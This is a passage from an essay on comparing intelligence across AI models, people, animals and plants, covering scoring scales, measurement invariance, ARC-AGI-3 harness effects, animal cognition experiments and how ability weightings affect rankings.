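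Even the gaps between models' scores depend on Epoch AI's assumption that a model's success on a test rises along a particular S-shaped curve as its ability increases. If we stretched part of the ability scale and changed the curve to match, the predictions and the order of the models would stay the same, but gaps that had been equal would no longer be equal.

A score of zero percent means no points on a particular test, which need not mean no ability. Percentages therefore aren't a ratio scale of ability, although having a zero makes them look more like one. GPT-4, for example, got no points for on-the-spot reasoning but would presumably have got some if the puzzles had been easier.

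The ratio also depends on how we combine the ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete failure in another. Fourati uses a more general kind of average,

average = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and a lower *p* penalizes uneven ones more heavily. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a system with scores of 100 and 0 gets 50, the same as one with two scores of 50. When *p* is 0.5, the uneven system gets only 25 and the even one still gets 50.

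With *p* at 0.5, GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 50 to 16. Averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, it leads by 24 to 7. GPT-5 is therefore 2.1, 3.1 or 3.4 times as good as GPT-4, depending on the formula. (Fourati uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, from an earlier version of the scores.)

Fourati's formula brings in another free choice. When *p* is 0, the average is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the *n* scores together and taking the *n*th root, so a single zero would make the whole result zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If we used a hundredth of full marks instead, the result would be about 39. (This figure is a recalculation.)

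Fourati argues that 24 is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 scored only 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because the score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and GPT-5 could have scored close to 58 percent on an easier set.

It makes sense to say "twice" about digits or moves because these counts have a natural zero. A person who can repeat 14 digits can repeat twice as many as someone who can repeat 7, and a player who needs 20 moves needs twice as many as one who needs 10. But we would need a further argument to conclude that the person who can repeat 14 digits has twice as much memory, let alone twice as much intelligence.

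### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

If a person and a program both have an IQ of 120, are they equally intelligent? We can conclude this only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that equal scores mean the same thing in the different groups tested. For a single question, the condition is

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability).

Once we know how able someone is, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change our estimate of their chance of answering correctly.

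One of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions is which letter is missing from "do_r". A person who can't answer it probably has trouble with spelling, but GPT-4 had trouble with single letters, even in words it used correctly, because it processed text in chunks that were usually longer than one letter. Correct answers can also mislead. A program with a dictionary and a command for reversing lists would get full marks for vocabulary and for repeating digits backwards. A person with those marks would probably also be good at reasoning, but the program might not reason at all.

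Chen complains that the media mislead the public by using IQ tests and college entrance exams to judge AI. In April 2025 the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's model o3 had an average IQ of 136 on Mensa Norway's online test, but only 116 on a test that had never been on the internet. About 99 percent of people score below 136, and about 86 percent score below 116. One likely reason for the gap is that o3's training data included the public questions or similar ones. Later models are much stronger, but interpreting their scores raises the same problem.

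Measurement invariance can fail even between groups of people. In 2004 Jelle Wicherts and colleagues studied the rise in average IQ scores between generations and found that the tests generally did not measure the same thing in each generation. Some parts of the tests had become easier relative to others, so the higher scores did not simply reflect higher general ability. We have even less reason to assume that a test measures the same thing in people and language models.

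Personality tests designed for people can fail when given to language models. In 2023 Tom Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. If a person did this, we would suspect they hadn't read the questions. The models' answers also didn't form the five separate factors that psychologists find in people.

To check an intelligence test in the same way, we would give it to many people and many AI models, and see whether the same questions are hard for both groups and whether the same abilities correlate in both. We would need a large and varied sample of models, which is hard to find because many of them learned from similar text. If the patterns differed, we could still use the test to compare people with each other, and perhaps models with each other, but not people with models.

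Even if the patterns were the same, the test might not measure intelligence. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues that AI testing must deal with this problem, as human and animal psychology do. It points out that when a test becomes influential, developers optimize their models for it, and the scores may come to reflect familiarity with the test's format. Coaching has the same effect on people's exam results.

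### Prior knowledge, practice and fair conditions

A system can get a high score because it learns well, or because it had more practice, more time or more help. Chollet tried to account for these advantages by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that his foundation released in March 2026, applies part of this idea. The games require only basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, and the foundation keeps some of them private so developers can't train on them.

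When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score for a leading AI model was 0.51 percent, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A score of 100 percent means finishing every level with no more moves than the human baseline. Of two models released soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

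By September the results were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself between moves. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can condense a long record to make room for more.

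The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, it never scored above 62.7 percent, even at the maximum setting. TNW also admits that its own news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated the difference between the models.

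OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under standard conditions. Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its record.

Which harness is fair depends on what we are comparing. ARC Prize wants a simple setup that is the same for every company's models, and it expects a future AGI to succeed under those conditions. That is a good reason to use the standard harness when comparing models with each other. But the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems fairer when comparing a model with a person.

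Neither harness reproduces the human conditions exactly, because the models could keep notes and the people had nothing to write on. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run its own programs, and it built tools such as a maze solver. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model turn its theory of each game into a program and test it. Their best result, 99 percent on the public games, also relied on second attempts by a stronger model at any game where the first model scored below 80, with the higher score kept. The human baseline came from people playing for the first time.

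The choice of harness can even change which model is ahead. In November OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, where it had only its notes, and 100 percent on the adapted one, where it had its usual memory. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 percent on the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of Astra. But the table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra at 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, presumably also with an adapted setup.

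A measure must also account for resources. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra clearly beat people on number of moves, using fewer than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient. If anything, the comparison favors people, because the baseline is the median for only those players who finished the level.

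Cost is harder to compare. Astra's best run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, but it estimates that the energy their brains used cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. The human cost is therefore about 19,000 times higher if we count wages instead of energy. A fair comparison has to count the same things for brains and computers, and there is no agreed way to do this.

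### Tasks that suit the body and the senses

Comparative psychologists have faced similar problems for much longer, because animals can't follow instructions and have very different bodies. In the 1980s these problems led Euan Macphail to propose, as a null hypothesis, that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, whether they are fish, birds or mammals. A rat may do better than a goldfish because the goldfish can't see the signal properly, can't easily make the response or isn't hungry enough. Macphail argued that researchers had not ruled out such explanations in any of the cases he reviewed.

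One of these cases was reversal learning. An experimenter rewards an animal for choosing the left side, then the right, then the left again, and so on. Rats make fewer mistakes with each change. In early experiments, goldfish seemed not to improve, which looked like a real difference in intelligence. But in later experiments with different equipment and training, goldfish improved too.

Critics objected that no experiment could ever refute Macphail's hypothesis, because we can always think of another reason why an animal might have failed. That is a good reason not to conclude that all vertebrates are equally intelligent, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality. But it doesn't weaken his warning, because we can test each alternative explanation, and we shouldn't blame an animal's failure on low intelligence until we have tested the most plausible ones.

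In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals of 36 species. In one task, animals learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the open end. The tube was then replaced with a transparent one, and the animals had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food they could see. In another task, an animal found food in one place several times and then watched someone move it to another place. It passed if it went to the new place first. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to the body.

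Some birds didn't fit this pattern. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which did about as well as great apes although their brains are far smaller. That year Sarah Jelbert and colleagues suggested that many animals might fail the other task because they don't follow the movements of a human hand. They trained some New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and these crows were then more likely to pass than crows that had practised an unrelated task. The test had apparently measured attention to human hands as well as self-control.

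Experience can also affect results. Jayden van Horik and colleagues reported in 2018 that pheasants did better on one kind of transparent obstacle if they had already encountered another kind. A bird that has never seen glass or plastic may peck at it because the material is unfamiliar. The pheasants' results on two tests meant to measure self-control were hardly related, so at least one of the tests probably measured something else.

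Jelbert's method is a good model for other comparisons. If we suspect that a system fails because of its body or senses, we can train or equip it for that part of the task and see whether it still fails. Test designers often make such adjustments for machines without much discussion. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI model can receive each screen as a grid of 4,096 numbers standing for colours, while people see the colours. Giving people the numbers would make the tests look more alike but the comparison much less fair.

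Another approach is to give organisms and machines the same virtual body. Animal-AI is a virtual arena in which a player moves to reach food, and its designers adapted the tests from research on animals. A competition in 2019 used 900 of these tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI systems in the same arena. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at going round obstacles and remembering where hidden objects were. Both groups were poor at using tools.

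These AI systems are now old. In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested general language models in the arena without special training. The models completed some of the tests, but children still did better. Much stronger models have appeared since, so neither result is a reliable guide to what AI can do now.

A shared virtual body removes some unfairness, because no participant has a physical advantage. But children who have played video games already know how to move on a screen, and a real crow couldn't use the virtual arena as easily as it uses a tube. We can compare crows and AI systems on tests with the same design, but if the crow takes its test in the real world, their bodies differ again.

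### Predicting performance on new tasks

If a score reflects a real ability, it should help us predict how a system will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. An average alone is often not enough for this. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty. System A solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 percent, but A will certainly solve a task at level 2 and B has only an even chance. Dhar and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how success changes with difficulty.

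In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues apply this idea to 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for features that make a task harder, such as its length. Each scale starts at level 0, for tasks that don't need the ability, and goes up to 5 and beyond.

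Written instructions explain what each level means. The researchers had a language model use them to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks, then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in mathematics but 2 in natural science will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in natural science, even if the mathematics is easy.

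Zhou and colleagues could predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly from the question's 18 levels. For large models such as GPT-4o, they were right about 88 percent of the time. We have to compare this with how often the model succeeds, because if it answers 80 percent of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80 percent of the time. Better evidence for their method is that it beat others that learned to predict success from the text of the questions, especially when the questions came from tests that their method hadn't been fitted to.

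The scales also give a direct check on construct validity. Zhou and colleagues found that a logical reasoning test based on civil service exams also required specialized knowledge. A test of reasoning about time contained only questions of medium difficulty, so it couldn't distinguish among weak systems or among strong ones.

Demand scales have an advantage over IQ for comparing very different systems. An IQ is a position in a population, whereas a score on a demand scale shows how hard a task a system can do. We can therefore compare two systems on a demand scale even if they don't belong to the same population.

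The present scales are for questions in words, and nobody has used them on a crow. The method should work for animals if researchers can describe what makes an animal's task hard, such as how long food stays hidden or how many turns lead to it. In 2023, John Burden and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the abilities of 68 entrants in the Animal-AI competition from the features of each arena. They still had to decide which features to include, and the steps on such scales may not be equal. But we can check these choices by how well they predict success in arenas that are new to the systems.

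### When the weights cannot change the order

Suppose that we have a fair test for each ability, so that each system has a profile of scores. People may still disagree about how much each ability should count. Sometimes this makes no difference to the order. If system A scores *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, system B scores *b*₁ to *b*ₙ and the weights are *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the difference between their totals is

*w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ).

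If A is at least as good as B on every ability and better on at least one, none of these terms is negative and at least one is positive. A therefore has the higher total for any set of positive weights.

In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, for example, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so it ranks higher whenever every ability has a positive weight. The size of its lead is still arbitrary. It leads by 30 points out of 100 with equal weights, but by less than half a point if the three tied abilities have 99 percent of the weight and the other seven share the remaining 1 percent equally.

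The order of GPT-4 and GPT-5 doesn't depend on how we divide up the abilities either. Hendrycks and colleagues also give scores for 47 narrower abilities, such as geometry and speech recognition, and GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all of them. The steps on each scale don't have to be equal, because stretching any of them would never put GPT-5 behind. Fourati's formula can shrink both models' scores to almost nothing, but it cannot put GPT-4 ahead.

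Changing the weights cannot change this order, but adding a new ability or using a more exact test could. Both models got 3 points for speed, but Hendrycks and colleagues mention that GPT-5 often takes a long time when it reasons before answering. If we timed every answer, GPT-4 might well be faster on some of them. Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that does better than another in some environments must do worse in others, but their proof applies when the list includes every computable environment. One agent can be clearly better than the others on a shorter list chosen for a purpose.

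When two profiles cross, so that each system is better at something, the weights decide. Imagine an adult who scores 7 out of 10 on every ability in the table. With equal weights, the adult leads GPT-5 by 70 to 57. But GPT-5 averages 9.67 on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and only 4 on the other seven abilities. If the first three together have a weight of *W*, divided equally, and the others share the rest equally, GPT-5's average is

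9.67*W* + 4(1 − *W*) = 4 + 5.67*W*.

This exceeds 7 when *W* is above about 0.53. A school that cares mostly about essays and exams would rank GPT-5 first, but an employer who needs someone to remember last week's meetings would rank the adult first.

We can still draw a conclusion if people disagree about the weights only within narrow enough limits. If everyone agrees that each ability should count for between 8 and 12 percent, GPT-5 can average at most 6.24, and the adult always scores higher. If the limits are 5 and 20 percent, GPT-5 can reach 7.55, and which of them scores higher again depends on the weights chosen. Reporting the range of weights under which each system leads is therefore more informative than reporting one total.

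When two systems are very different, each will usually be better than the other at some abilities. If each of ten abilities were equally likely to favour either system, independently of the others, one system would be ahead on all ten in only about one comparison in 500. Such a complete lead is more common between an old AI model and its successor, because the successor tends to be better at most things, but we have no reason to expect one between a person and a machine.

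### Where a plant would fit

A seedling can't take most of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, because it can't read, speak or move a pointer. A zero should mean that a system took a test and failed, so the seedling shouldn't get zeros for tests it never took. If it did, GPT-4 and every literate adult would rank above it under any weighting. That ranking would also depend on the list including only human abilities. If we added the ability to steer growth by faint blue light, the seedling would score higher on that ability, and the ranking would then depend on the weighting.

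It makes more sense to use abilities that experimenters can test in almost anything that responds, such as habituation, associative learning and planning. A rat has all three. *Mimosa* very probably habituates, but no experiment has reliably shown that it or any other plant learns by association, and there is no good evidence that plants plan.

We can deal with the uncertain scores by trying the lowest and highest values the evidence allows. If plants learn by association after all, the rat is level with *Mimosa* on two abilities and ahead on planning. If they don't, the rat is ahead on both associative learning and planning. The rat ranks higher in both cases, and we don't need to choose any weights.

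This ranking depends only on whether each organism has the ability. If we measured how long habituation lasts, *Mimosa* might do better than the rat, since the plant's response may stay weaker for weeks. The profiles would then cross. The profiles of *Mimosa* and a chess program already cross, because the program can plan but can't habituate. To rank one above the other, we would have to decide whether planning or habituation matters more.
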